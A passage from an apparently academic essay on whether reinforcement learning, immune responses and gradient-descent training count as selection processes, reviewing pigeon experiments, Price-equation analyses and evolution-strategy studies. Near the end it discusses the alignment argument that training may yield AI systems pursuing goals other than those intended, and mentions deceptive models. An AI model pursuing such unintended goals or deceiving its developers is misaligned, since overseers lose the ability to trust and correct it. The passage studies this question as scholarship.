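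The model also adapts at a plausible speed. Kulubekova tested it on a task that Michael Davison and Baum had given pigeons, in which the payoff ratio changed several times in a session without any signal. The model's sensitivity to the ratio was close to zero right after each change. Just before the tenth reinforcer, it was 0.82 when reinforcers were frequent and 0.55 when they were scarcer. The pigeons had also adjusted faster when food was more frequent.

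The model also reproduces a more surprising result. When two options pay off with the same fixed probability per response, live animals come to prefer one strongly, especially when the payoff rate is high. Neither matching nor maximizing reward predicts this preference, because however an animal divides its responses, it gets the same amount on average and its behavior matches the payoffs.

Some of the agreement depends on how the researchers set up the model. The numbers 511 and 512 are neighbors, but their binary forms, 0111111111 and 1000000000, differ in every digit. Behaviors for the first lever all begin with 0111 and those for the second with 1000, so a single mutation can't turn a behavior for one lever into a behavior for the other. When the researchers put the levers where the digits differ less, the model switches between them too often and its preference weakens. Andrei Popa and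 McDowell compare the difference in digits to the short delay that experimenters impose on animals after a switch, which also discourages rapid alternation. That makes the choice reasonable, but the rules of selection do not produce the realistic behavior by themselves.

It is unclear whether the model's fit shows that animals contain a population of behaviors. Riley calls the model biologically implausible and notes that it cannot generalize across a large range of stimuli or organize simple actions into complex ones. As an alternative, Riley built two neural networks whose connection weights encode what the population would be like, without storing a list of behaviors. Learning changes these weights.

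At first the networks behaved differently from McDowell's model. Riley traced an important part of the difference to genetic drift. When no reinforcer arrives, the model chooses parents at random, so some behaviors become more common by chance. Adding a small amount of reinforcement at every step had a similar effect and brought the first network's behavior close to the model's. A system that adjusts one set of weights can therefore behave nearly the same as one that breeds 100 competing behaviors, so an observer can't tell from behavior alone which system an animal resembles.

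### The objection that the causes differ

In 2000 the psychologists Tonneau and Sokolowski argued that selectionist analogies for reinforced behavior are generally useless and probably misleading. In their view, reinforcement resembles natural selection only superficially and works through entirely different mechanisms. They concluded that the two share no causal structure, so knowing how natural selection works would tell us nothing detailed about learning.

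Reinforcement differs in mechanism from natural selection because it changes the animal itself, whereas natural selection can change a population without changing any of its members. An account of learning has to describe the change in the animal, which might involve the timing of a signal or the strength of a connection, and evolutionary biology does not describe it.

*Why Do Individuals Seek Information?* acknowledges that earlier attempts to formalize behavioral selection relied on an analogy, and proposes a functional connection instead. Reinforcers such as food are events that statistically predict an animal's evolutionary fitness. If behavior that brings more of them becomes more common, learning will tend to serve the same end as natural selection. The theory expresses this with the Price equation. *Behavioral selection in structured populations* (Borgstede, 2024) extends the theory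 from identical individuals to populations whose members differ.

This reply explains why natural selection would produce animals that learn from reinforcers. It doesn't show that learning and natural selection work alike, because the Price equation holds whatever the mechanism. McDowell's model better answers the charge that the comparison with evolution is useless, since it started from that comparison and made detailed predictions that turned out well. But given Riley's networks, even that success shows only that the comparison can lead to good models. Tonneau and Sokolowski seem right about causes but too pessimistic about the comparison's usefulness.

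### Which trait was selected

In 1989 Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini wanted selection to replace learning, but he later turned against natural selection too. In *What Darwin Got Wrong*, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini (2010) agree with Skinner that the theories of operant conditioning and natural selection are almost identical. Both have a random generator of traits and a filter, and both exclude any influence from future or merely possible events. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini then use the resemblance against Darwin, asking why biologists still accept natural selection when psychologists have abandoned Skinner.

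Their case against Skinner is that people respond to consequences they only imagine. Someone who has never been punished for cheating on taxes may consider it, think about prison and decide against it. Palmer similarly grants that much human behavior is right the first time. A driver going to Boston consults a map rather than wandering about and getting closer with each trip.

Skinner answered that people learn to follow instructions because doing so has had good results before. This may explain why people trust directions. But when one person finds a route by trial and error and describes it to others, they can drive it correctly the first time. The directions specify each turn in advance, so for these drivers this is instruction in the immunologists' sense, even if selection produced both the route and the habit of following directions.

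Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's main objection to Darwin concerns traits that always occur together. Suppose every frog that snaps at flies also snaps at small dark moving dots, because in its pond all such dots are flies. Frogs with this habit leave more offspring. Biologists want to say that selection favored catching flies, but the same frogs survive whether the trait is described as catching flies or snapping at dots. A plant breeder can intend to produce one trait and not its companion, but nature has no intentions. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also deny that there are general laws of selection that could distinguish the two traits, and they conclude that Skinner's theory is false but Darwin's is empty. The problem also applies to reinforcement, since food that follows a response also follows everything that accompanies it.

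The best reply is that traits can occur together and still differ in what they cause. Sober had illustrated this with a toy in which balls fall through holes of different sizes. If the smallest balls are all green, only green balls reach the bottom. The toy still selects for small size and not for greenness, because a small red ball would also fall through and a large green one would not. This is true without anyone intending it. Ned Block and Philip Kitcher made a similar causal argument against the book in 2010. Flies feed a frog and dark dots as such do not, so there is a fact about which of them helped frogs survive.

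The reply works less well for what an animal learns. In an experiment George Reynolds published in 1961, two pigeons received food for pecking a key that showed a white triangle on a red background, and none when it showed a white circle on green. Both learned when to peck. Reynolds then showed them the colors and shapes separately. One bird pecked mainly at the red key and the other mainly at the triangle.

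Both features had predicted food perfectly, so reinforcement favored neither, yet the birds came to respond to different ones. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini are therefore right that a history of reinforcement can leave open what an animal has learned. They are wrong if they infer that there is no fact about what it learned, because Reynolds discovered this by separating the features and observing how each bird responded.

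## General definitions of selection

Much of the dispute over reinforcement is about what the word "selection" should cover. The philosopher David Hull thought that people who apply it outside evolutionary biology go wrong by starting from genes and reasoning by analogy. In *A Mechanism and Its Metaphysics* (1988), he proposed starting instead from a general account that favors no single example. He considered the immune system a good reason to want such an account, because its response to antigens differs from natural selection as radically as changes in scientific ideas do.

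Hull also limited how general the account could be. It had to include biological evolution, the immune response and cultural learning, but exclude lead balls rolling down inclined planes and planets circling the sun. If every natural process counted as selection, describing learning as selection would be uninformative.

A rolling ball changes its position and a planet repeats its orbit, but neither process makes one kind of thing more common than another. Even Price's very wide definition of selection, which requires only that amounts change in relation to some trait, excludes both. Processes that sort things without copying them are harder to classify. Sober's toy, for example, lets only small balls fall through. Price's definition counts this sorting as selection, even though the toy doesn't learn.

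### Darden and Cain's schema

Darden and Cain had a practical aim. They thought that many scientific theories belong to types, and that a scientist with a new problem could build a theory by filling in the blanks of a type that had worked before. Selection theories suit problems in which one thing comes to fit another, as antibodies fit antigens. Their schema for such theories has five steps:

1. A set of individuals exists in an environment. Some have a certain property and others lack it, and the environment contains a critical factor that makes the property matter.
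2. Individuals with the property interact with the environment differently from those without it.
3. Because of the critical factor, having the property causes some individuals to benefit, while those without it suffer.
4. The individuals that benefit, or something associated with them, may then reproduce more.
5. Over a longer period there may be further benefits.

For moths on sooty trees, the property is dark color and the critical factor is the darkness of the bark. For lymphocytes, the property is a particular receptor and the critical factor is the antigen's shape.

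Darden and Cain separate steps 2 and 3 because a difference in interaction doesn't always matter. Toads with longer tongues can catch insects that are farther away, but if insects are plentiful, every toad gets enough to eat and a longer tongue gives no benefit. They also separate benefit from reproduction. A breeder who wants grapes with few seeds picks plants that are bad at reproducing and grows more of them.

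The requirement that the individuals share an environment draws on an example from Sober. Suppose two populations live on opposite sides of the universe and one grows faster. The difference in growth is not selection, because no common cause acted on both populations.

When Darden and Cain applied the schema to Edelman's theory of neuronal groups, they found that his 1978 version did not specify which property of a group's connections makes the group respond well to a signal, or which feature of the signal that property has to match. This was useful because anyone developing the theory would have to specify both.

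The schema's weak point is the word "benefit". Darden and Cain concede that it is vague and sounds like a value judgment, but they wanted a term that would apply to moths, cells and groups of neurons. Only steps 1 to 3 are required, so the schema includes anything we are willing to describe as benefiting. For example, it includes hard pebbles on a beach, which benefit from their hardness if staying whole counts as a benefit.

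### Replication, variation and interaction

Hull later developed a stricter definition with the immunologist Rodney Langman and the behavior analyst Sigrid Glenn in *A general account of selection* (2001). It requires replication, variation and interaction with the environment. Replication must alternate with interaction, and the interaction must affect which variants replicate more. *Multiply concurrent replication* (Hull and Glenn, 2005) likewise describes selection as repeated cycles in which interaction causes differences in replication.

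This excludes the toy, since falling through a hole doesn't make a ball produce more balls. It also excludes a single round of sorting, however thorough. The definition applies to its three intended cases as follows:

| Process | What replicates | What interacts with the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Genes | Mainly whole organisms |
| Immune response | Lymphocytes, with their receptor genes | Antibodies, which bind antigens |
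| Operant learning | Unknown, probably something in the nervous system | Responses, which have effects outside the animal |

The organism has a different role in each kind of selection. In natural selection, it is the main thing that interacts with its environment. In the immune response, it is only a container, because the antibodies and antigens are both inside it. Operant behavior mostly involves things outside the organism, such as a lever and the food it delivers, and changes the nervous system as a result. An animal's offspring do not inherit the changes that the immune response and operant learning make during its lifetime.

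Hull and colleagues add that all three processes are extremely wasteful, and that this waste is the main reason they can generate complexity and novelty. The immune system, for example, makes huge numbers of lymphocytes that never meet a matching antigen.

Operant learning is a difficult case. *Units of Interaction, Evolution, and Replication* (Glenn and Madden, 1995) compared the responses within an operant to the organisms within a species. Reinforcement acts on differences between responses, as natural selection acts on differences between organisms, and later responses keep the reinforced features. But Glenn and Madden wrote that the unit of replication was unknown, and suggested only that it was somewhere in the nervous system. The 2001 definition thus required something that Glenn, one of its authors, had been unable to identify. Hull and Glenn later described genes and antibodies as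 relatively unproblematic, but wrote that operant learning and cultural evolution pose more serious problems.

### Objections to the operant case

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with short commentaries, many of which objected to its treatment of replication. Grantham (2001), in *Do operant behaviors replicate?*, argued that operant conditioning isn't selection by the article's own definition. The definition requires entities that reproduce and form lineages, and operant behaviors don't reproduce.

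Tonneau and Sokolowski (2001), in *Is operant selectionism coherent?*, agreed, and thought the process was more like directed mutation than natural selection. A directed mutation would be one that the environment steers toward what is useful. How well this comparison fits depends on what food changes in the animal. If a rat already has separate tendencies to press hard and to press gently, food may strengthen one relative to the other. If food reshapes a single tendency, directed mutation is the better comparison.

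Behavior is also hard to divide into units. Eckerman and Kemp (2001), in *Selection*, pointed out that evolution acts on objects, while behaviors are events, and that psychologists don't agree on the right unit of analysis. Okasha (2001), in *Which processes are selection processes?*, argued that whether an operant lineage is evolving depends on how many responses we count as one sequence. Suppose a rat alternates between light and heavy presses. The same behavior is a lineage that changes every generation if we count each press as a generation, but one that doesn't evolve if we count each pair of presses, because all the pairs are alike.

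Pepper and Knudsen (2001), in *Selection without multiple replicators?*, thought the most basic problem with the definition was that it did not require several replicators to exist at the same time. A rat makes one lever press at a time, so a press has no simultaneous competitors. McDowell's model avoids this problem by giving the simulated animal 100 potential behaviors at once, but nobody has found such a population in a real animal.

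Another commentary objected that the article hardly mentions stimuli when discussing behavior, although its definition gives the environment a central role. A pigeon that gets food for pecking a red key but not a green one learns when to peck, and a count of its pecks alone would miss this. Treating "pecking red" and "pecking green" as separate variants would solve this problem. It would not help with behavior that stimuli elicit directly, as in classical conditioning, which the commentary said the article also omitted. The omission is serious for a general theory of learning, but less so for an account meant to cover only operants.

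Some commentators wanted to drop replication instead of operants. Skipper (2001), in *The causal crux of selection*, argued that the causal core of selection has no inherent connection to replication, and explained what this meant for Hull and colleagues' criticism of Darden and Cain. Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *The role of information and replication in selection processes*, similarly argued that an abstract description of selection should help scientists recognize it in new areas, so it shouldn't include features that only some selection processes have. Baum (2001), in *Two stumbling blocks to a general account of selection*, proposed replacing replication with recurrence and placing two responses in the same lineage if they had the same effect on the environment.

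*Selection in operant learning may fit a general model* (2001) supported the original account, arguing that it readily fits operant learning, where the process is well understood but the mechanism is not. *Operant Learning and Selectionism* was more cautious. It accepted that evolution and operant learning do similar things, but stressed that their mechanisms differ. It added that the parallels had not yet produced new insights into behavior, though they might.

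Hull, Langman and Glenn replied to the commentaries on their article in *At last* (2001). They reported that the commentators had largely accepted variation and interaction but criticized replication, especially its appeal to information. The commentators thought, with some reservations, that the account might fit genes and the immune system, but not operants. Hull and his coauthors concluded that, if nothing else, their article had shown that selection is less straightforward than it may seem.

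Grantham's objection seems right as long as the definition stands and nobody has found the replicator. But psychologists can still call operant learning selection if they use a different definition. In Borgstede's model, for example, the strength of behavioral selection is the variance of an individual's behavior multiplied by the value of the extra reinforcement that a small change in behavior brings. Selection then requires that the behavior varies and that changing it affects reinforcement, but it doesn't require anything to replicate.

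In *Selection as a cause versus the causes of selection*, Catania (2001) suggested classifying the many kinds of selection instead of restricting the word to one of them. This is probably the best approach, as long as nobody assumes that one kind can achieve whatever another can.

### Garson's account of function

The philosopher Justin Garson came to the question of copying by asking what it means for part of an organism to have a function. A nose helps a person breathe and holds up glasses, but only breathing is its function. According to the selected effects theory, the function of a trait is the effect for which selection favored it. If striped zebras left more offspring because their stripes deterred biting flies, deterring flies is a function of the stripes. The theory also allows for malfunction. A broken arm still has its function, because that depends on the history of arms rather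 than on what this arm can do now.

Traditional versions of the selected effects theory of function apply only to things that reproduce. In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, Garson (2016) argues that this restriction is arbitrary. Synapses don't reproduce in any obvious sense, but some survive while others wither because of differences in their activity. A surviving synapse's activity therefore helps explain why it is still there. Past effects explain zebra stripes in the same way, so Garson thinks that anyone who accepts the explanation for stripes should accept it for synapses.

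The same reasoning applies to trial-and-error learning. The philosopher Ruth Millikan held that such learning creates functions because a later behavior is a copy of an earlier one. Garson suggests it is more accurate to say that the animal retains one disposition over another. *Functions and Populations* (Garson, 2024) gives the example of an infant who learns that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a softer one. This description removes the need to find out what the cry replicates, but it also leaves out the replication that Hull, Langman and Glenn required.

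Garson claims only that differential retention is enough to create functions, not that it is natural selection, and takes no position on how to define "natural selection".

The obvious objection to defining selection without copying is that selection would then happen almost everywhere. On a beach, soft rocks wear away faster than hard ones, until only the hard ones remain. Their hardness explains why they are still there, but nobody would say that resisting erosion is its function, or that a hard rock that eventually crumbles has malfunctioned. Millikan and others had used similar objections to argue that selection requires copying.

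In *What Biological Functions Are and Why They Matter*, Garson replies that selection acts only within a population, meaning a group whose members affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. A class of students is such a population if only the top ten pass, but not if everyone above a fixed mark passes. The nerve endings on a young muscle fiber qualify if, as Changeux suggested, they compete for a limited supply of some substance. Rocks that merely lie on the same beach do not qualify, even though the same waves wear them all down. Garson's condition is stricter than Sober's because a common cause is not enough to meet it.

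But rocks on a real beach can affect one another. A boulder may shelter pebbles from the waves, and hard stones may grind down soft ones. If any influence is enough to make a population, these rocks are one, and their hardness has a function. Requiring the members to be rivals wouldn't solve the problem, because a hard stone that outlasts a soft one by grinding it down is its rival too. Garson now accepts that earlier statements of the theory created new problems, and has revised the notion of a population to deal with them. Synapses seem different from rocks, but mutual influence alone doesn't explain the difference.

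### What each definition requires

The definitions differ least on variation and most on copying. In the table below, Garson's row is about the kind of selection that gives a part a function, and Maynard Smith's is about natural selection acting on units of evolution.

| Definition | Population | Variation | Differential retention | Copying | Inheritance | Repeated cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
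| Price | Any set | Yes | Yes, or another change in amounts | No | No | No |
| Darden and Cain | A set in one environment | Yes | Some kind of benefit | No | No | No |
| Garson | Members affect one another | Yes | Yes, or differential reproduction | No | No | No |
| Hull and colleagues | Not explicit, according to Pepper and Knudsen | Yes | Through differential replication | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maynard Smith | Yes | Yes | In survival or number of offspring | Yes | Yes | Yes |

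Antibodies, synapses, neuronal groups and operants have these ingredients to different degrees:

| Case | Population | Variation | Differential retention | Copying | Inheritance | Repeated cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibodies, with the cells that make them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Synapses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Possibly |
| Neuronal groups | Yes, if they exist before the experience | Yes | Yes, as strengthening | Not shown | Not shown | Not in the original theory |
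| Operants | Yes, if the members are kinds of behavior | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |

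## Whether gradient descent on one network is selection

An ordinary training run starts and ends with one network, so it isn't obvious what the population could be. It might be the network itself, its weights, larger parts of it, or other networks close to it. In each case, training counts as selection only if the variants exist before an update and the update retains some of them more than others.

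### A population of one

The simplest choice is to treat the network as the only member of its population. A single member can't differ from the average, so the covariance in the Price equation is zero.

In the one-weight network described at the start, one step of gradient descent moved the weight from 1 to 1.8. There was one network before the step and one after it, so its fitness is 1, and the Price equation becomes 1 × 0.8 = 0 + 0.8. The whole change is in the transmission term, and so is the change at every later step.

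For the network as a whole, instruction is a good description of gradient descent. The training example determines the slope, and the slope determines the change before the network has tried anything else. It would not be enough that the change falls in the transmission term, since changes in that term need not be instruction.

### Weights as the population

We could also treat a network as a population of weights. If a weight's trait is its value, training changes the traits but leaves exactly one of each weight, so the covariance is again zero. To find selection, we have to treat a weight's strength as its amount and something fixed, such as which units it connects, as its trait.

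*Pruning as Evolution* (2026) does something similar with groups of weights. Each group has a population mass that grows when its fitness is above average and shrinks when it is below. When groups overlap in function, some die out even though they contribute something.

Unlike the replicator equation, plain gradient descent makes no comparison with an average. If a weight connects an input directly to the output, its next change depends on the slope of the loss and not on how strong the connection already is. A connection that starts at zero can therefore grow as fast as a strong one, whereas under the replicator equation a type that starts with no share of the population never gains any.

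The resemblance is closer when a signal passes through two weights in succession. The strength of such a path is the product of its weights, and the slope of the loss for each weight is proportional to the other weight. Suppose two paths carry different inputs, one through two weights of 0.2 and the other through two weights of 0.1. Their strengths are 0.04 and 0.01. If strengthening either path would reduce the loss equally fast, a step might add to each weight half the value of the other weight in its path. The weights become 0.3 and 0.15, and the strengths become 0.09 and 0.0225. Both paths have grown by a factor of 2.25, so the gap between them has widened from 0.03 to 0.0675.

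If strengthening the first path reduced the loss twice as fast, its weights would rise to 0.4 and its strength to 0.16, a factor of 4. In this example, a path's growth depends on its current strength and its usefulness, as in the replicator equation. Since each path keeps carrying the same input, this is selection in Price's sense. In larger networks, paths share weights, and what a path computes can change along with its strength. Those changes belong to the transmission term in Price's equation.

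### Circles that survive training

The best evidence of selection among the parts of one network comes from *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024). Its networks learned clock arithmetic, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit. With 59 numbers, for example, 40 + 30 = 11.

The network represents each number by a list of values called an embedding, which is random at first. After training, the embeddings place the numbers around several circles, like the hours on a clock face. Each circle puts the numbers in a different order, and with 59 numbers there are 29 possible circles. The random embeddings contain a faint trace of all 29. Training strengthens three to five of them, and the others fade almost to nothing.

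Ding and colleagues measured the strength of each circle before training and then trained the network many times from the same embeddings. Circles that started stronger survived more often, with a correlation of 0.85. They also changed the strength of one circle before training. It survived in nearly every run when they made it much stronger than the rest, but rarely when they made it much weaker. How fast a circle grew in the first few steps also helped predict whether it would survive.

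The studies of degeneracy lacked this kind of evidence. Weakening a circle beforehand also partly parallels Ada and Byrt's removal of the immune cells that matched an antigen. So there is a good case that these networks sort among variants that exist before training.

Training also changes the variants as it sorts them. A surviving circle starts as a scatter of points and becomes a clear circle only during training. In another experiment, the researchers made two circles strong and left all the others close to zero. The strongest always survived, but the network sometimes revived one of the nearly absent circles instead of keeping the second-strongest, which looks more like growth than retention.

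In the purest case of selection, the researchers froze the random embeddings and trained only the later layers, so training could change only how the network used the embeddings. The network did much better on new problems once each embedding had more values than there were numbers to represent. An embedding that large already contains perfect circles, which the later layers can learn to pick out.

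Clock arithmetic is unusual because mathematicians can list the useful circles without training a network. Nobody has a comparable list for a language model. Ding and colleagues compare their circles to "winning tickets", small subnetworks that can match the full network when trained alone. Researchers find winning tickets by training the full network and then pruning it. A winning ticket still needs training, so it is a promising start rather than a finished variant.

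### Nearby networks, imagined and real

The population could instead consist of imagined networks, slightly different from one another and clustered around the actual one. Frank derives gradient steps from such a population, in which the average weights change by the variance of the weights multiplied by the slope of fitness. Grimmer accordingly treats the learning rate as the population's variance.

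For the one-weight network, selection and gradient descent give nearly the same result. Suppose a population of these networks has normally distributed weights with mean 1 and variance 0.001, and the logarithm of each network's fitness is minus its loss. After one round of selection, the average weight is 1.0159. One step of gradient descent from a weight of 1, with a learning rate of 0.001, gives 1.016.

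In the Price equation, the selection term accounts for all of this change, whereas for a population of one, the transmission term accounts for all of it. Both descriptions are consistent with the equation. Which one is right depends on whether the other networks existed, and in an ordinary training run they did not.

Grimmer acknowledges this, calling the division into subpopulations "merely an analytical bookkeeping device". For the division to represent evolution faithfully, each step also needs random noise whose variance equals the variance that mutation adds in each generation, minus any increase in the learning rate. If mutation adds 0.0001 and the learning rate falls from 0.001 to 0.0009, the noise needs a variance of 0.0002. Ordinary training doesn't follow this rule, and Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent, needs further changes. Grimmer has therefore found a way to simulate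 evolution with gradient descent, but hasn't shown that every trained network evolved.

Researchers can also create slightly altered copies of a network and select among them. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) copied a pretrained language model many times, 5,000 in one test, and added random numbers to each copy's weights. They scored the copies on sample problems, kept the best 50 and combined their answers by vote. With the same amount of computation, this method mostly matched or beat standard methods of further training, although some of the gain came from better formatting of the answers.

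This is selection in Price's sense, since the copies existed before anyone scored them and the scores only determined which ones stayed. Some of the copies kept had scored well only by luck, though. When *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the procedure with 300 copies and kept the best 20, on average only a fifth of those still beat the original model on new math problems.

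These results show that selection can replace some gradient descent, but they don't show that gradient descent is selection. They suggest that the two differ, because useful neighbors around small or untrained models were so rare that random sampling could not find them. Gan and Isola say that these models need a structured search such as gradient descent.

### Mutation that matches gradient descent on average

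The strongest argument for equivalence comes from Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*. They trained a single network by a kind of hill-climbing:

1. Add a random number to every weight. The numbers have a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
2. Calculate the loss of the mutated network.
3. Keep the mutation if the loss has not increased, and otherwise restore the old weights.

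If σ is small enough, the loss near the current weights is almost linear, like an evenly sloping hillside. Only the part of the mutation that points straight downhill or uphill then affects the loss. Call this part d, with downhill positive. It has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, so half of all mutations go downhill and survive. Rejected mutations count as zero, which gives:

average step = ∫₀^∞ d × e^(−d²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) dd = σ / √(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

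In every other direction, positive and negative changes are equally likely to survive, so they cancel out. The average step therefore points straight downhill, like a step of gradient descent. Unlike an ordinary gradient step, it isn't longer where the slope is steeper. Whitelam and colleagues restore this dependence on steepness with a rule that sometimes accepts a harmful mutation.

They checked the result by training a network with 7,489 weights to reproduce a sine curve. When they averaged the weights from 100 separate mutation runs, they got almost the same network as gradient descent produced. The match is exact only as the size of the mutations approaches zero.

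Tiny mutations are equally likely in all directions, and only the slope of the loss makes one direction better than another. A rule that favors improvement therefore moves down the slope on average, as gradient descent does. With larger mutations, the curvature of the loss also affects which ones survive, whereas a gradient step depends only on the slope.

The average also leaves out most of the movement. Accepted mutations move the weights downhill by about 0.8σ on average. In a network with n weights, they also move them by about σ in each of the n − 1 directions at right angles to the slope, and these movements combine to give a sideways distance of about σ√(n − 1).

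Over many attempts, sideways moves partly cancel while downhill moves accumulate. On a constant slope, total downhill progress catches up with total sideways wandering after about π × (n − 1) attempts:

| Number of weights | Downhill distance per accepted mutation | Sideways distance per accepted mutation | Attempts until downhill progress catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.8σ | 9σ | 280 |
| 7,489 | 0.8σ | 87σ | 23,500 |
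| 4 billion | 0.8σ | 63,000σ | 12.6 billion |

Random movement across the slope does no harm if the loss is perfectly linear, but real losses curve. If the loss curves upward about equally in all directions, mutations have to shrink in proportion to 1/n to be useful, and the number of attempts grows in proportion to n. Backpropagation instead finds every slope in a single calculation, which takes only a few times as much computation as running the network.

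In practice, mutation can work better than this suggests. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used it to adjust every weight in language models with billions of them. Their method, evolution strategies, tests several mutants at each step and combines their mutations, with those that scored well counting more. But *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that training a language model from scratch this way takes a large population at each step, and that methods that test one random direction at a time are unsuitable.

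Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, measured how far the weights wandered in a model with 4 billion of them. They trained the model on four tasks in turn, once with evolution strategies and once with a gradient-based method. Both methods reached similar accuracy, but evolution strategies moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far. Most of that movement behaved like a random walk, and the two methods changed the weights in directions almost at right angles to each other. Hoy and colleagues' explanation is that mutation succeeds because the weights can change in many directions with little effect on the task.

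Such changes can still affect other abilities. The model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 77.5 to 73.8 percent with evolution strategies, but rose to 78.3 percent with gradients. Evolution strategies did better on a test of following instructions. Two methods that perform equally well on the trained tasks can therefore leave a model with different abilities on other tasks.

### Training as development

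Some researchers compare training to the development of an organism rather than the evolution of a species. In *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022) use "development" for everything that turns an algorithm's written description into a trained model. They compare backpropagation to the growth of blood vessels. Vessels grow in response to signals from cells that need oxygen, without genes specifying each one, and weights likewise adjust to the training data.

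Kaznatcheev and Kording see evolution in the field's methods. Each year's papers describe a variety of algorithms that take features from earlier ones. Some features spread while others disappear. On this view, the population consists of algorithms, and a generation is a year's research.

Grimmer makes a similar distinction in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*. He calls the updates within one training run "ontogenic" (part of an individual's development) and changes from one run to the next, such as better starting weights, "phylogenic" (part of a lineage's history). Grimmer uses noisy gradient steps to simulate evolution across runs but still treats the steps within each run as learning, so the same mathematics can describe either process.

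Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, used selection as a separate process to improve networks' ability to learn by gradient descent. They briefly trained each network in a population by gradient descent and scored the result. They then created the next generation from mutated copies of the weights the best networks had *before* training. In a task that involved learning the attributes of plants and animals, 4,000 generations of selection left the networks no better at the task before training, but they could then learn it in 148 passes through the data, compared with about 1,600 for networks that had not gone through selection.

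This division is useful because it specifies what offspring inherit, but it doesn't rule out selection within a single run. The loss of surplus nerve endings and the sorting of lymphocytes are also part of development, and a network could likewise develop as a whole while its circuits compete.

### The dispute over the evolution analogy

The choice between evolution and development also divides writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that natural selection favored people who passed on their genes but produced people who want other things, such as sweet tastes, and who invented sweeteners without calories. They expect training to produce systems whose goals similarly differ from what their developers trained for. The philosopher William MacAskill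 replied the same year that evolution wasn't trying to produce creatures that would maximize their fitness in new environments, whereas AI developers will be trying to do the equivalent.

Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, defends the analogy on different grounds. Training a language model is slow, takes far more text than any person reads, and can wipe out old skills while adding new ones. Once trained, however, the model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Buckman therefore compares training to evolution, and learning from the input to the learning a person does in a lifetime. Buckman admits that the analogy is imperfect, since a large language model has more parameters than human DNA could hold, and starts a conversation with far more knowledge than a newborn has.

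*Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023) argues instead that gradient descent corresponds to learning within a lifetime. Evolution shaped the brain's structure and its ways of learning, whereas developers choose a network's structure and use gradient descent as its way of learning. In a reply, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes largely agreed. He traced part of the dispute to differing views of psychology, since people who think that evolution built much of the mind directly, as Steven Pinker does, will find the comparison with evolution more natural than people who think that it mostly built a learner.

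Another reply compared gradient descent to the way *E. coli* bacteria find food. A bacterium spends more time swimming in a fairly straight line when it meets more of the chemicals that attract it, and otherwise tumbles at random. A single bacterium can roughly follow a gradient this way, without any selection among bacteria, so it is a good counterexample to the idea that anything that follows a gradient on average must be a form of selection.

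Both analogies are partly right, and which is better depends on the conclusion being drawn. Buckman's comparison is reasonable for the amount of data and the division into a slow phase and a fast one, but misleading about how improvements accumulate. Evolution can affect an adult's brain only through a genome too small to list the brain's connections, and the genes a parent passes on don't contain what the parent learned. Gradient descent changes the connections directly, and each step builds on all the previous ones.

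Yudkowsky and Soares's warning relies only on the claim that a process can shape a system by a standard without giving the system that standard as a goal, which is much weaker than a full analogy. Byrnes, who rejects the broader comparison, accepts evolution as an example of this and adds that other examples would work equally well. But a single example shows only that such a mismatch is possible, not how likely it is in networks that developers train by a different process.

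### Which definitions count training as selection

*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur 2026) defines cumulative selection without requiring a population or reproduction. A system undergoes it if the system's features vary randomly over time, some of its states last longer than others, and each state tends to last about as long as the states just before it. Arthur concludes that stochastic gradient descent qualifies. Random batches of examples supply the variation, and the weights change less as they approach a good solution. In the one-weight network, for instance, the first three steps are 0.8, 0.48 and 0.288, so values near the solution last longer.

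Arthur concedes that the gradient biases this variation, but sees little harm in including biased searches and compares them to selective breeding. The comparison doesn't quite work, because breeders choose among animals that already differ, while a gradient guides the variation itself. The definition also oddly excludes the one-weight network, which learns perfectly well but fails Arthur's first condition because it has a single training example and therefore no random variation. So if random batches are what make training a form of selection, selection doesn't explain why training works.

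The table applies the definitions to gradient descent on a whole network, to gradient descent on parts such as the circles, and to Whitelam and colleagues' mutation procedure:

| Definition | Whole network | Parts of the network | Mutation procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | No | Yes, if strength counts as amount | Yes, between the old and new versions |
| Darden and Cain | No | Yes, if growing stronger is a benefit | Yes |
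| Garson | No | Yes, if the parts affect one another | Yes |
| Hull and colleagues | No | No, because the parts do not replicate | Only if saving an altered version is replication |
| Maynard Smith | No | No, because the parts do not multiply | No, because only one network remains |
| Arthur | Yes, with random batches | Not needed | Yes |

The imagined population around a network would meet even Maynard Smith's conditions if it existed. Among real things, the parts of a network are the best candidates for undergoing selection. Whether they qualify depends in each case on whether they existed before training and how much they changed.

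### What the word would add to an explanation

If a researcher finds a circle in a trained network, one explanation is that the circle reduced the loss, so gradient descent strengthened it. This explanation doesn't require selection. Calling the process selection adds the claims that some version of the circle existed before training and that it outlasted alternatives. There is good evidence for both claims in the case of clock arithmetic, but the first is false for a mechanism that took shape only during training.

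The word "selection" can also suggest comparisons that never took place. Saying that training selected an honest model over a deceptive one suggests that both existed and the honest one scored better. Gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss at the current weights. A better network with different weights has no effect on training unless the steps happen to lead toward it, so a network's high score doesn't by itself explain how training arrived at it.

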